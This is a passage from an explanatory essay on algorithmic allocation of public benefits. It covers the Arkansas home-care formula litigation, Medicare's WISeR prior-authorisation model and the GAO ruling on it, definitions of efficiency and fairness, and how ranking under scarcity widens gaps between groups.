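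The seven recipients, including Bradley Ledgerwood, a man with cerebral palsy, sued in state court in January 2017 over how the department had adopted the formula. Arkansas law requires an agency to give public notice of a new rule, and the department had published a notice in late 2015 when it merged the two older programmes. The recipients argued that the department never disclosed the switch to RUGs in this notice. The department replied that it had substantially complied with the law and that recipients knew about the change anyway.

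The trial judge ordered the department not to change the plaintiffs' hours while the case continued, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order in November 2017. It agreed that the cuts could do irreparable harm and that the plaintiffs would probably win. It also held that they did not have to go through the department's appeals process before suing.

The Arkansas Department of Human Services had held a formal rulemaking, with a notice and a hearing, but the notice did not tell the public that a formula would replace the nurse's judgment. In May 2018 the trial judge ruled that the notice had failed to describe, in the words of the department's web page, "the specific nature and significance" of the change in method. He barred the department from using RUGs to set anyone's hours until it had properly adopted the method.

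The department could not go back to letting nurses set the hours. A federal official at CMS wrote to the state's Medicaid director that "the State may not use nurse discretion to allocate attendant care hours", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. The official added that CMS would not approve a subjective method such as professional discretion. Removing discretion was therefore federal policy as well as state policy, but the federal policy did not specify how many hours any group should receive.

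The department issued an emergency rule that used the same method. The trial judge blocked the rule and held the department in contempt. According to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019), the state supreme court disagreed because the department had followed the legal procedure for emergencies. Justice Kemp wrote in dissent that the department "appears to have circumvented" the May order, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Justices overturn contempt of court order*.

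A permanent new rule took effect in October 2018. The trial court lifted the ban after finding that the department had adopted the rule properly. The department still wanted a ruling on the old notice, but the Arkansas Supreme Court dismissed its appeal in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019) because there was no longer a live dispute. The court declined to define how closely an agency must follow the notice rules to comply "substantially".

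Ledgerwood and the other plaintiffs had established that the state had to notify the public before making such a change. No court in the case ruled that the formula gave people too little care. In terms of the five-premise argument, the state had made the value choices without the required public process. A proper rulemaking could fix that without changing anyone's hours, but it would fix the officials' ignorance of their own algorithm only if the comments prompted them to study it.

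### The replacement tool

In January 2019 the state switched to another assessment, in which nurses employed by Optum ask the questions and an algorithm assigns each person to a tier that determines eligibility. (The Markup names Optum as the developer of the hospital software that used spending as a stand-in for illness.) De Liban told The Markup that the new tool disqualified about 30 per cent of those previously eligible.

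Under Medicaid rules, a state may not reduce someone's care while a timely appeal is pending. Three recipients appealed and asked for their care to continue, but the department cut it anyway, and they went without for two or three months. The department called this a mistake. The recipients alleged that its computers were programmed to reduce or end benefits by the tenth day after the notice, whether or not anyone had appealed. If so, a default setting took away a legal protection that no lawmaker had voted to remove. In *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let their lawsuit proceed without deciding whether the allegation was true. The state settled for $460,000, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023).

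### How a denial earns money under WISeR

Private health insurers often require prior authorisation, which means they pay for a treatment only if the doctor gets approval before providing it. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026) explains that traditional Medicare, which the federal government runs, has rarely required this. On 1 January 2026 CMS began a six-year trial called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington. It covers services that CMS suspects doctors overuse, such as steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds.

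A doctor in one of these states can ask for approval before providing such a service. A technology company selected by CMS then uses tools such as machine learning to compare the patient's records with Medicare's coverage criteria. A doctor who skips this step can treat the patient and send in the bill, but the same company reviews the bill before Medicare pays it. Ordinary Medicare contractors still process the payments, but they have to follow the company's decision.

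WISeR doesn't rank patients against each other, and approving one person's injection doesn't take one away from someone else. So the premise that an allocator must rank competing claims fits WISeR less well than it fits ARChoices, which has a limited number of places. Someone still has to decide whether a borderline patient meets WISeR's criteria, and the companies have a financial interest in that decision.

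CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* sets out how the companies earn money. When a company refuses approval in advance, the calculation starts from the average Medicare spending on that service in the region. When it rejects a bill, the starting point is the *averted spending*, the amount that Medicare would otherwise have paid. CMS then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the company's accuracy and speed. If the discount is a percentage that comes off the starting amount, the formula is

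payment = S × (1 − d) × r × q,

where S is the starting amount, d the discount, r the payment rate and q the quality adjustment.

The methodology gives no percentages, so every figure in this example is invented. A clinic in Ohio asks to implant a nerve stimulator, for which average spending in the region is $20,000. A discount of 10 per cent leaves $18,000. The company's payment rate of 10 per cent brings that to $1,800, and a quality adjustment of 0.95 reduces it to $1,710. If reviewing the request costs the company $100, it earns $1,610 from a denial that stands and loses $100 on an approval.

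CMS has built in several protections against wrongful denials. A licensed clinician must confirm each denial, though how well such reviewers catch a computer's mistakes is an empirical question. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with another clinician, and the company bears the cost of every further review. The company can earn only one payment per patient for the same service, however many times the request is resubmitted. It receives nothing for a denial that is later overturned on resubmission or appeal, and CMS can take back money it has already paid.

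If a denial has probability p of being overturned, the company's expected gain in the example is (1 − p) × $1,710 − $100, ignoring the cost of further reviews. The gain would still be $755 if half of all such denials were overturned, so losing the payment after an appeal strongly deters wrong denials only where patients and doctors contest most of them. In Arkansas, many people never appealed cuts they did not understand.

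Audits could deter a company more. Suppose it makes 1,000 correct denials like the one in Ohio and earns $1,710,000 before costs. It then adds 50 wrong denials that nobody contests, but CMS's auditors find them and CMS lowers the company's quality adjustment from 0.95 to 0.90. The company now earns $1,620 for each of 1,050 denials, or $1,701,000, which is $9,000 less than before. CMS can also withhold payment altogether or expel a company from the trial. The deterrent depends on whether auditors find the wrong denials and how far CMS is willing to lower the adjustment.

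The payment formula is effectively part of an objective function. It rewards companies for avoiding spending on treatment that fails the criteria, and it counts the harm of a wrong denial only if an appeal or audit reveals it. The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, warned CMS that paying companies by the volume of denied services could lead them to refuse care that some patients need. CMS set and announced this payment method itself. The companies' influence lies in how their software and clinicians interpret the criteria.

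### What the GAO decided

CMS maintains that WISeR does not change Medicare's coverage or payment rules. Doctors must supply the same documents to meet the same criteria, only earlier. In the notice announcing the model, *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), CMS adds that previous, narrower experiments with prior authorisation contributed to large reductions in spending on the services they covered.

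In December 2025 four senators asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether that notice was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. This 1996 law requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect, and gives Congress a fast procedure for rejecting them. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes CMS, had told some congressional offices about WISeR informally but had not submitted the notice to Congress.

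GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), issued on 12 May, concluded that the notice was a rule and that the department had to submit it. The decision did not hold that prior authorisation was a bad idea or that any company had wrongly refused a patient. GAO said the model's ultimate effects on coverage decisions were still unclear.

Under the law, a rule is an agency statement about the future that implements or prescribes "law or policy", or describes an agency's procedures. This definition is so wide that almost any announcement of a new claims process would meet it. GAO found that the notice prescribed a new policy of having technology companies review claims. The harder question was whether the notice was exempt as a procedural rule that does not "substantially affect the rights or obligations" of people outside the agency.

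GAO accepted that WISeR was procedural but found that it substantially affected outsiders. The notice transferred the power to decide from the ordinary contractors, which are paid according to what their reviews cost, to companies that used new technology and earned money when claims were not paid. Medicare already pays some auditors a share of the money they recover, but those auditors review claims only after payment. GAO reasoned that a new decision-maker with different methods and a different financial interest could reach different results under the same criteria.

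The department argued that the notice was merely guidance, that WISeR was a voluntary model, and that eligibility and coverage had not changed. GAO answered that the law covers guidance too. The technology companies had volunteered, but doctors in the six states who provided the listed services could not opt out. They had to request approval in advance or have the bill reviewed. Previously, less than 1 per cent of Medicare claims had been reviewed manually. GAO considered it enough that the new process could change the outcome of a claim, even if the criteria stayed the same.

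Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* reports that Democrats in Congress introduced resolutions to repeal WISeR after the decision. The attempt failed in the Senate in July 2026. The vote gave elected politicians a chance to stop the model, which the 2015 notice did not give the people of Arkansas. But the failed repeal is weaker than an endorsement, because a repeal has to pass both chambers and survive a possible veto, while CMS could start the model without any vote.

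### What changed in the first six months

Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published the first large study of the model in the medical journal JAMA in October 2026. They used electronic health records to compare the six WISeR states with the rest of the country (Levin-Scherz, 2026, *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*). Steroid injections into the spine fell by 7 per cent in the WISeR states and rose by 14 per cent elsewhere. Use of the other services in the model fell by 22 per cent in the WISeR states and by 4 per cent elsewhere.

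The study also looked at services that CMS had planned to include but never did. These fell by 2 per cent in the WISeR states and rose by 5 per cent elsewhere, a difference that was not statistically significant. A general decline in medical care in those six states would probably have reduced these services too, so WISeR probably caused most of the drop in the services it covered. But the effect weakened between the first and second quarters. The records also included patients who were not on Medicare, so the figures do not measure the change among Medicare patients alone.

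These results support GAO's view that a new procedure can change what patients receive even when the coverage criteria stay the same. They do not show that the companies refused people who qualified. Some doctors may have stopped ordering injections that never met the criteria, which is what CMS wanted. Others may have postponed or given up on a justified treatment because of the paperwork. Neprash and Barnett could not tell whether the procedures patients did not receive would have been wasteful.

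The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group that sued the government for documents in March, has published relevant records. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) describes the group's earlier releases as showing delays and denials of care, "operational chaos" and reports of patient harm. EFF released more than 800 additional pages in October. Such records can show that a safeguard failed in particular cases, but EFF opposes the way the government is using the technology, and a collection of complaints does not give a rate of wrongful denials. To estimate that rate, independent clinicians would need to review a random sample of requests, including those that the companies approved.

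### What the legal tests ask

Neither outcome depended on whether a computer was involved. The Arkansas judge objected that a public notice had left out a change that determined how much care people received. He could have made the same objection if the department had given its nurses a printed table of hours. The parole board in *Pickus* lost a similar argument over such a table.

GAO relied in part on a 1982 case about Medicare payments, *National Association of Home Health Agencies v. Schweiker*. Some home nursing agencies could send their claims either directly to the federal health department or to a contractor, until the department told them to use contractors only. An appeals court held that this instruction, which involved no algorithm, substantially affected the agencies' rights. In the WISeR decision, GAO mentioned both artificial intelligence and the companies' pay as reasons why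 results might change.

A test based on effects prevents a government from avoiding scrutiny by calling a system technical. It also spares an agency from defending every piece of software as if it were a law, since a faster program that reaches the same decisions would usually not count as policy. The threshold is low, at least as GAO applies the test, because a possible effect on claims is enough. Meeting it requires only a procedure, such as a public notice or a report to Congress. Arkansas followed the procedure in 2018 and was then able to use its formula again.

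It works best when an agency announces something that people can challenge. Fries estimated that the decision to use the version of RUGs without diabetes reduced care for about a fifth of recipients, but the department had published nothing about it. The decision came to light because De Liban asked Fries during the trial to work out one woman's group by hand.

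## What "efficient" means, and why it does not pick one outcome

The Arkansas courts ruled on how the state had adopted its formula and did not have to decide what a good division of care hours would look like. Economists have exact but differing answers to that question, and they call several of them "efficient."

A small example shows how the meanings differ. An office has 12 hours of home care a week to divide between two people, A and B. Each hour gives A 3 units of benefit and B 1 unit, however many hours each already has. A unit might be a point on a scale of how well someone manages washing, dressing and eating.

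### Pareto efficiency

An allocation is *Pareto-efficient* if no change would make one person better off without making another worse off. Suppose the office gives A 6 of its 12 hours and B 5. This allocation is inefficient because either person could have the remaining hour without taking time from the other. Once the office hands out all 12 hours, extra time for one person has to come from the other, so every split is Pareto-efficient, including those that give everything to A or everything to B.

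The boiler scheme also has many efficient outcomes. If every applicant would benefit from a boiler and the council installs all 200, the result is Pareto-efficient whether the council chose the households by predicted hospital admissions, by lot or in alphabetical order. An official who calls the result efficient in this sense is telling the applicants who missed out only that every boiler was installed.

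### The Kaldor–Hicks test

Nearly every real decision makes somebody worse off, so we can't use Pareto's standard to separate good decisions from bad ones. In 1939 two economists in Britain, Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, proposed a looser test. A change passes if the people who gain from it could fully compensate the people who lose and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay.

Suppose the office gives A 3 hours and B 9, and is considering giving A all 12. A would gain 27 units and B would lose 9. If each of them values a unit at £10, A's gain is worth £270 and B's loss is £90. A could pay B £100 a week and both would prefer the new arrangement, so the change passes the test. Any other transfer of hours from B to A passes for the same reason, so the split that gives B nothing ranks highest.

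Cost-benefit analysis applies this test to roads, vaccines and regulations. Analysts put a money value on every gain and loss, add them up, and recommend the project if the total is positive.

If A actually paid the £100, nobody would be worse off, and the change would also meet Pareto's standard. Without the payment, B loses nine hours of care. In *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012) argue that where cash payments are possible, the sum of everyone's benefits is the only admissible measure of efficiency. They note that such payments are not feasible in many allocation problems, such as allocating donor organs, and they trace the conflict between efficiency and fairness to that fact. They still measure efficiency by the sum in these cases, partly because practitioners do.

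### Three rules and one formula

The *sum-maximising rule* picks the allocation with the largest total benefit. Each hour produces three times as much benefit for A as for B, so A gets all 12 hours. A's benefit is 36 and B's is 0.

The *maximin rule* picks the allocation in which the worst-off person does best. Here A gets 3 hours and B gets 9, which gives each of them 9 units of benefit, because any other split would leave one of them with less.

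*Proportional fairness* maximises the product of the benefits. If A gets x hours, the product is 3x × (12 − x), which is largest when x is 6. The benefits are then 18 and 6. Everyone gets some benefit where that is possible, because a single zero makes the whole product zero. The rule can also be understood by comparing percentage gains and losses. At a split of 9 and 3 hours, moving one hour to B would cost A 11 per cent of its benefit and raise B's by 33 per cent, so the move would increase the product. At 6 and 6, moving another hour would cost A the same percentage that B would gain, and would not raise the product.

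All three allocations use every hour, so all are Pareto-efficient. Their totals are 36 for the sum-maximising rule, 24 for proportional fairness and 18 for maximin.

A single formula, *alpha-fairness*, contains all of these rules. It tells the office to maximise

W = Σ u^(1 − α) / (1 − α), or W = Σ log u when α = 1,

where u is a person's benefit, Σ means adding up over everyone, and α is a number from zero upwards that someone has to choose. At α = 0 the formula is the plain sum. At α = 1 it gives proportional fairness, since maximising a sum of logarithms is the same as maximising a product. As α grows without limit, the result approaches maximin. In the care example, a little calculus shows that A ends up with 3^(1/α) times as much benefit as B.

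| α | Hours for A and B | Benefits for A and B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sum-maximising) | 12 and 0 | 36 and 0 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 9 and 3 | 27 and 3 | 30 |
| 1 (proportional fairness) | 6 and 6 | 18 and 6 | 24 |
| 2 | 4.4 and 7.6 | 13.2 and 7.6 | 20.8 |
| no limit (maximin) | 3 and 9 | 9 and 9 | 18 |

Every row is Pareto-efficient. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Energy Resource Allocations* (2024), which uses the formula to share gains among energy users, describes raising α as moving along the Pareto frontier from the sum-maximising outcome to the maximin outcome.

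Where an office should stop moving hours from A to B depends on α, which *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) treats as an exchange rate. If A has r times as much benefit as B, one more unit for B makes up for a loss of r^α units to A. With benefits of 18 and 6, r is 3. At α = 1, a unit for B therefore offsets a loss of 3 units to A. That is exactly what A loses for each unit B gains when an hour moves, so there is no reason to move another. At α = 2, a unit for B offsets a loss of 9, and the office should keep moving hours until r has fallen to about 1.7. The paper concedes that it is not obvious which value suits a given application. A town council choosing between 1 and 2 would probably find the table above more useful than the formula.

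### Units and starting points

The totals of 36, 24 and 18 assume that a unit for A counts as much as a unit for B. Suppose the office instead records each person's benefit as a share of the most that person could get. A's maximum is 36 units and B's is 12, so an hour is now worth one twelfth to each of them, and every split of the 12 hours adds up to 1. The sum-maximising rule, which previously gave A all the hours, now rates every split as equally good, even though neither person's condition has changed. The result changes because dividing by the maximum gives B's units three times the weight of A's.

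Whether the office may rescale each person's numbers depends on what the numbers mean. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) allows rescaling when the numbers only express each person's preferences among the options, because their scale is arbitrary. It rules out rescaling years of life, minutes of delay and sums of money, which have a meaning of their own. If care would give A 36 more months of life and B 12, treating these gains as equal means counting one month for B as much as three for A. Points on a scale of daily living are a harder case, since nobody knows whether a point matters as much to one person as to another.

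Measuring benefits in money does not remove the problem. If B is rich and would pay £40 for an hour of help, while A is poor and could pay only £15, the hours would go to B under a cost-benefit analysis, even though A gets three times as many points from each hour.

This kind of rescaling does not change the proportionally fair allocation. Dividing A's benefits by 36 and B's by 12 divides every product by the same number, so the largest product is still at 6 hours each. The maximin allocation does change, because when the office measures shares, the worst-off person does best at 6 hours each, where each person gets half of what was possible for them.

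Proportional fairness depends on the baseline from which benefits are measured. Suppose A already scores 12 on the daily-living scale without any help and B scores 0, and the office applies its rule to people's final scores instead of their gains. Proportional fairness then maximises (12 + 3x) × (12 − x), where x is A's hours, so A gets 4 hours and B gets 8. Maximin would give B all 12 hours, bringing both people to a score of 12. The sum-maximising rule still gives all 12 hours to A, because adding the same 12 points to every total does not change which total is largest.

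Public institutions differ in whom they put first. *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Das, 2022), which draws on the political theorist Jon Elster, describes how most American homelessness services serve whoever is worst off before getting help. Some selective public schools admit the pupils who will be strongest afterwards, even if the school adds little. Battlefield medics treat the people who will benefit most from treatment. Das argues that computer scientists took their objectives mainly from economics, and that institutions often follow priorities that match none of the standard objectives.

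Even a rule of helping whoever gains most can fail to maximise the total gain. An office might have one flat and one hostel place for two homeless applicants. The first would gain 10 from the flat and 8 from the hostel, and the second 9 from the flat and 1 from the hostel. If the office starts with the largest single gain, it gives the first applicant the flat, for a total of 11. Giving the flat to the second applicant instead produces a total of 17. Both assignments are Pareto-efficient, because switching from either one to the other would leave one applicant worse off.

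Mathematicians have tried to choose a rule by listing conditions that any fair rule should meet. *The Price of Fairness* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2011) reviews the best-known list for two people. A rule should waste nothing, ignore people's names, and give the same answer whatever units are used to measure each person's benefit. Removing an option that the rule did not pick should not change the answer. And if the most B could get rises at every level of benefit for A, B should not end up with less. No rule meets all five conditions. John Nash proved in 1950 that only the product rule meets the first four. In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky showed that replacing the fourth condition with the fifth leads to a different rule, which gives both people the same share of their own maximum.

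Both theorems narrow the choice for anyone who accepts their premises, but both rely on the condition about units. Someone who thinks that A's 3 units really are three times B's 1 unit has a reason to reject that condition, and with it both proofs.

### The price of fairness

The *price of fairness* is the share of the largest possible total that is lost by following some other rule:

price of fairness = (largest total − total under the fair rule) / largest total.

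In the care example, proportional fairness lowers the total benefit from its maximum of 36 to 24, a loss of one third, and maximin lowers it by half.

Bertsimas and colleagues introduced the measure in their 2011 paper, partly with air traffic in mind. When bad weather forces American regulators to reschedule flights, researchers can compute the schedule that minimises the total cost of delay. But the regulators had adopted hardly any of these proposals, apparently because some airlines would have been worse off. Knowing the most that a fair schedule could add to that cost would help a regulator decide whether to insist on one.

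Their main theorem gives such a limit for n people:

proportional fairness: price ≤ 1 − (2√n − 1) / n
maximin: price ≤ 1 − 4n / (n + 1)²

For two people, proportional fairness reduces total utility by at most 8.6 per cent from its maximum, and maximin reduces it by at most 11.1 per cent. For five, the limits are 30.6 and 44.4 per cent. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* lowers the two-person limit for proportional fairness to 6.7 per cent.

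Those figures make the loss from fairness between two people look small, yet in the care example fairness reduced the total by a third. The theorem assumes that everyone could get the same maximum benefit, but in the example A's maximum is 36 and B's is 12. For unequal maximums, the 2011 paper has a second theorem, which limits the loss under proportional fairness to about 45 per cent here. The newer paper's formula gives a limit of exactly one third, so the care example is the worst possible case for two people with these maximums.

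The maximin price of one half is higher than the bounds proved in either paper, because Bertsimas and colleagues apply maximin to each person's benefit as a share of the most that person could receive. Under their definition, each person gets 6 hours and the price is one third. If the office also adds up benefits as these shares, every split has the same total and the price of fairness is zero.

The theorems also require the set of achievable benefits to be *convex* (and closed and bounded). Roughly, this means that if two outcomes are possible, so is any blend of them. Many public goods can't be blended this way, though hours of care can. The 2011 paper gives an example in which all of a resource brings one person a benefit of 1, while half of it brings almost nothing. A course of medicine might work like that. If half a course is worth 0.01, splitting it between two patients produces a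 total benefit of 0.02 instead of 1, and the price of fairness is 98 per cent. Tossing a coin for the full course restores the blend, because each patient then has an expected benefit of 0.5 and the expected total is still 1.

The limits are of little use for large groups. With a thousand applicants, as in the boiler scheme, they are 94 per cent for proportional fairness and 99.6 per cent for maximin. These are worst-case losses, and a particular scheme may lose far less, so a council would have to run its own data under each rule to find its actual loss.

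The word "price" also implies that the largest total is the normal outcome and that fairness is something bought. In their 2012 paper, the same researchers reversed the measure and examined how much the lowest benefit falls when a planner pursues a larger total. In the care example, B has 9 units under maximin, 6 under proportional fairness and none under the sum-maximising rule. The price of efficiency, which falls on B, is therefore one third under proportional fairness and 100 per cent under the sum-maximising rule.

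### Ventilators and a rule that switches

Hospitals often change their rule for deciding which patients get priority. In normal times doctors tend to treat the sickest first, but under many emergency plans they should favour patients who are more likely to survive. New York State's 2015 guidelines for a flu pandemic, for instance, are designed to save the most lives when ventilators run short.

*Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez, 2026) models this change. In its illustration, a vulnerable patient has a 10 per cent chance of survival without a ventilator and 20 per cent with one. A stronger patient has a 50 per cent chance without one and is certain to survive with one. Because the illustration assumes that a ventilator doubles everyone's chances, treating the vulnerable first saves fewer lives. If ventilators added more to the chances of the vulnerable than to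 those of the strong, treating the vulnerable first would save the most lives.

The planner cares about the average chance of survival and about the lowest one. The weight on the lowest rises with society's overall welfare, v. In the simplest version the weight is v itself:

v = (1 − v) × average + v × lowest.

Welfare appears on both sides, so the planner has to solve for it, which gives v = average / (1 + average − lowest). This circularity is deliberate, because it ensures that the weight always agrees with the welfare it produces. Under a cruder rule, each possible decision can contradict its own justification. Suppose a hospital saves the most lives if welfare is below 0.4 and otherwise helps the worst-off. It has one ventilator and two patients, one strong and one vulnerable. If it treats the strong patient to save the most lives, welfare is the average chance of survival, 0.55, which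 is too high for the emergency rule to apply. If it treats the vulnerable patient to help the worst-off, welfare is the lowest chance of survival, 0.2, which is low enough that the emergency rule should have applied.

Now take 100 patients and 60 ventilators. The model's results depend on how many of the patients are vulnerable.

| Vulnerable patients | Expected survivors, strongest first | Expected survivors, vulnerable first | Welfare, strongest first | Welfare, vulnerable first |
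|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76 | 72 | 0.458 | 0.474 |
| 20 | 72 | 64 | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| 30 | 68 | 56 | 0.430 | 0.412 |

The best policy treats the vulnerable first when there are fewer than 20 vulnerable patients and the strongest first when there are more, so one extra vulnerable patient can reverse the order of treatment. Echenique and colleagues prove that such a threshold exists for any supply of ventilators, that it falls as ventilators become scarcer, and that no intermediate policy beats both.

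The table shows why. Treating the vulnerable first raises the lowest chance from 10 to 20 per cent whether 10 or 30 patients are vulnerable, but it leads to 4 extra deaths when there are 10 and 12 when there are 30. A planner with a fixed weight would also switch at some point. If the weight stayed at 0.474, its level with 10 vulnerable patients, the switch would come at about 22 or 23 vulnerable patients instead of 20. In this example, most of the effect comes from the growing number of extra deaths, and the shifting weight only makes the switch come a little earlier. Once there are more vulnerable patients than ventilators, treating them first cannot raise the lowest chance, because at least one of them goes without a ventilator under either policy. The strongest-first policy is then better whatever the other numbers are.

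The model rests on the principle that if a society prefers an unequal outcome to an equal one, it must still prefer it when everyone's benefits shrink in proportion. The alpha-fair rules rank outcomes the same way at every scale, so they cannot represent priorities that change as benefits shrink. But Echenique and colleagues also work out the opposite principle, under which a society cares more about its worst-off members as it gets poorer, and that mathematics is also sound. During the Asian financial crisis of 1997, Indonesia directed school scholarships to its poorest pupils, which fits the second principle better than the first. Choosing between the principles is a value judgment in Simon's sense, so it cannot be settled by either proof.

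### What an efficiency claim establishes

When an agency calls its allocation optimal, it means optimal under a particular rule, for benefits that someone measured in a particular unit from a particular starting point. Every split in the alpha-fairness table is optimal in this sense, including the one that leaves B with nothing. Even if the software computes the optimum correctly, people can have good reason to object to the rule.

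Pareto efficiency is a weaker but useful claim. If an allocation fails the test, somebody could have had more without anyone else getting less, and a supporter of any of the rules in the table should want to fix that. Such failures are easy to overlook. For example, two people may each have a carer at a time that would suit the other better, and a swap would help both without using another hour. Even a rule designed to protect the worst-off can cause waste. A rule that only requires raising the lowest benefit gives no reason to use a spare physiotherapist who can help only the second-worst-off patient. The full version of maximin in the 2011 paper therefore raises the lowest benefit as far as possible, then the second lowest, and so on.

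The test can detect only the waste that the office measures. If B values having the same carer every week and the benefit scale leaves this out, a reshuffle that appears to harm no one may make B worse off.

An efficient allocation is also not necessarily better than an inefficient one. When the office gave A 6 hours and B 5, the benefits were 18 and 5, and an hour went unused. Giving A all 12 hours would end the waste but leave B with no care. The office could instead end the waste by giving B the spare hour.

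## How ranking people under scarcity widens gaps between groups

The racial gap in the hospital software came from a poor target variable, but a gap can also appear when the target is right and every score is accurate. It only requires that places are scarce and that one group has a larger share of its members near the top of the ranking.

### Serving by category or by fixed shares

Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, compare two common ways of giving priority. Under *hierarchical prioritisation*, an agency sorts applicants into categories, ranks the categories, and serves everyone in the top one before anyone in the next. Hospital emergency departments often work like this. If the places run out partway through a category, Moon and Guha assume that everyone in it has an equal chance. For a category of n people, with h people in the categories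 above it and m places in total, each person's chance P is

P = 1 if m is at least h + n
P = (m − h) / n if m lies between h and h + n
P = 0 if m is no larger than h.

Under *weighted prioritisation*, each category gets a fixed share of the places. A city might reserve part of its shelter space for Indigenous people, for example. If w is the category's weight and W is the sum of all the weights,

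P = w × m / (n × W), or 1 if that comes to more than 1.

In this simple version, any places that a category cannot fill stay empty.

Suppose 100 people apply for housing, 50 from group X and 50 from group Y. Thirty people from X and 10 from Y are classified as high-risk, and the other 20 from X and 40 from Y as low-risk. If an agency has 60 homes and serves high-risk applicants first, it houses all 40 of them and has 20 homes left for the 60 low-risk applicants, who each have a one-in-three chance. If it has only 20 homes, each high-risk applicant has a one-in-two chance and low-risk applicants have none.

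| Homes | X housed | Y housed | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30% | 10% | 20 | 3 |
| 40 | 60% | 20% | 40 | 3 |
| 60 | 73% | 47% | 27 | 1.6 |
| 80 | 87% | 73% | 13 | 1.2 |

Cutting the supply from 60 homes to 20 shrinks the gap between X and Y from 27 points to 20 but nearly doubles the ratio, even though X and Y are treated the same within each category.

With fewer than 40 homes, only high-risk applicants can get one, and the ratio stays at 3 because 60 per cent of group X and 20 per cent of group Y are high-risk. Moon and Guha argue that relative disparities can become arbitrarily large as resources shrink, but this requires the top category to have hardly any members of one group.

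Reserving a fixed share of homes for each risk category dampens the effect. If the agency reserves 60 per cent for high-risk applicants and 40 per cent for low-risk ones, 20 homes are enough for 23 per cent of X and 17 per cent of Y, and 60 homes are enough for 70 per cent of X and 50 per cent of Y. In both cases, the share of X housed is 1.4 times the share of Y. But when there are only 20 homes, 8 go to low-risk applicants while 28 high-risk applicants go without.

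### Why officials and applicants can disagree

Moon and Guha applied both designs to counts of people in Toronto's shelters from October 2024. They supposed that the city gave families priority over single adults for permanent housing and could house only 5 per cent of the shelter population. Refugee claimants are more common among the families, so 5.5 per cent of them would get housing, compared with 4.4 per cent of everyone else. An official would see a difference of about one person in a hundred, but to a single man who is not a refugee, it may look as though refugees have a 26 per cent better chance than he does. Reserving 70 per cent of the housing for families and 30 per cent for single adults would reduce that figure to 13 per cent.

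Moon and Guha suggest the ratio is closer to what applicants experience. They did not interview applicants, but they cite earlier ethnographic work on single homeless men, who came last for almost every kind of help.

A weakness of the ratio is that it depends on whether one counts the people who got something or the people who missed out. *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities* (Houweling, Kunst and colleagues, 2007) gives an example from Brazil, where rich women were 1.38 times as likely as poor women to have a skilled attendant at a birth, but poor women were over 20 times as likely as rich women to have none.

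In the housing example, increasing the supply from 20 homes to 60 makes the groups more equal in their chances of getting a home but less equal in their risk of refusal. With 20 homes, the agency turns away 90 per cent of Y and 70 per cent of X, a ratio of 1.3. With 60 homes, it turns away 53 per cent of Y and 27 per cent of X, a ratio of 2. Both groups are much better off with the extra homes.

Across 43 low- and middle-income countries, Houweling and colleagues found that ratios between poor and rich tended to be higher where an outcome was rarer. Gaps in percentage points tended to be small where the outcome was very rare or very common. There were clear exceptions, such as Kazakhstan, which had fairly low child mortality but almost no relative gap. Houweling and colleagues recommend judging either measure alongside the overall level of the outcome. An agency could do that by publishing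 the number of places and the share of each group that received one, so that officials and applicants could work out whichever comparison they care about.

### What accuracy does to the ratio

Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, ask how the ratio changes as a ranking becomes more accurate. In their model each person has a true level of need, Z, and one group's average need is higher than the other's by an amount Δ. The agency sees only a score:

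score = ρ × Z + √(1 − ρ²) × random noise.

The number ρ measures accuracy. At 0 the score is pure noise and the ranking amounts to a lottery, while at 1 it matches need exactly. Everyone whose score exceeds a threshold t gets a place, and t rises as places become scarcer. If D is the needier group's chance of a place divided by the other group's chance, then for high thresholds

D grows in proportion to exp(t × ρ × Δ).

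The formula follows from the shape of the bell curve, which thins out faster and faster away from its centre, so a small lead in the average becomes a large lead among extreme cases. Because the formula multiplies t by ρ, greater accuracy barely changes the ratio when places are plentiful but raises it substantially when they are scarce.

In a simulation of 20,000 people split equally between two groups, one group's average need was half a standard deviation higher than the other's. With a perfectly accurate score and places for 95 per cent of people, 97.4 per cent of the needier group and 92.6 per cent of the other group got a place. With places for only 5 per cent, 7.4 per cent of the needier group and 2.6 per cent of the other got one, a ratio of about 2.9. If ρ, the correlation between score and need, is only 0.2, the same model gives roughly 5.5 and 4.5 per cent for those scarcer places,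 a ratio of 1.2.

The ratio grows exponentially with the threshold, but the threshold rises slowly as the number of places falls. In this simulation, cutting places from 5 per cent of people to 1 per cent would raise the ratio only from 2.9 to about 3.9.

Moon and colleagues then analysed two real datasets. One covers 583 families involved with the Children's Aid Society of Toronto, a child welfare agency, between 2022 and 2025. An LLM read 37,201 case notes and labelled each by whether it showed progress towards the family's goals. A family's risk score was the share of its notes that showed no progress. The average score was 0.443 for inner-city families and 0.385 for families further out. When only the top 5 per cent of scores qualified for extra attention, 9.1 per cent of inner-city families qualified, compared with 3.2 per cent of the others.

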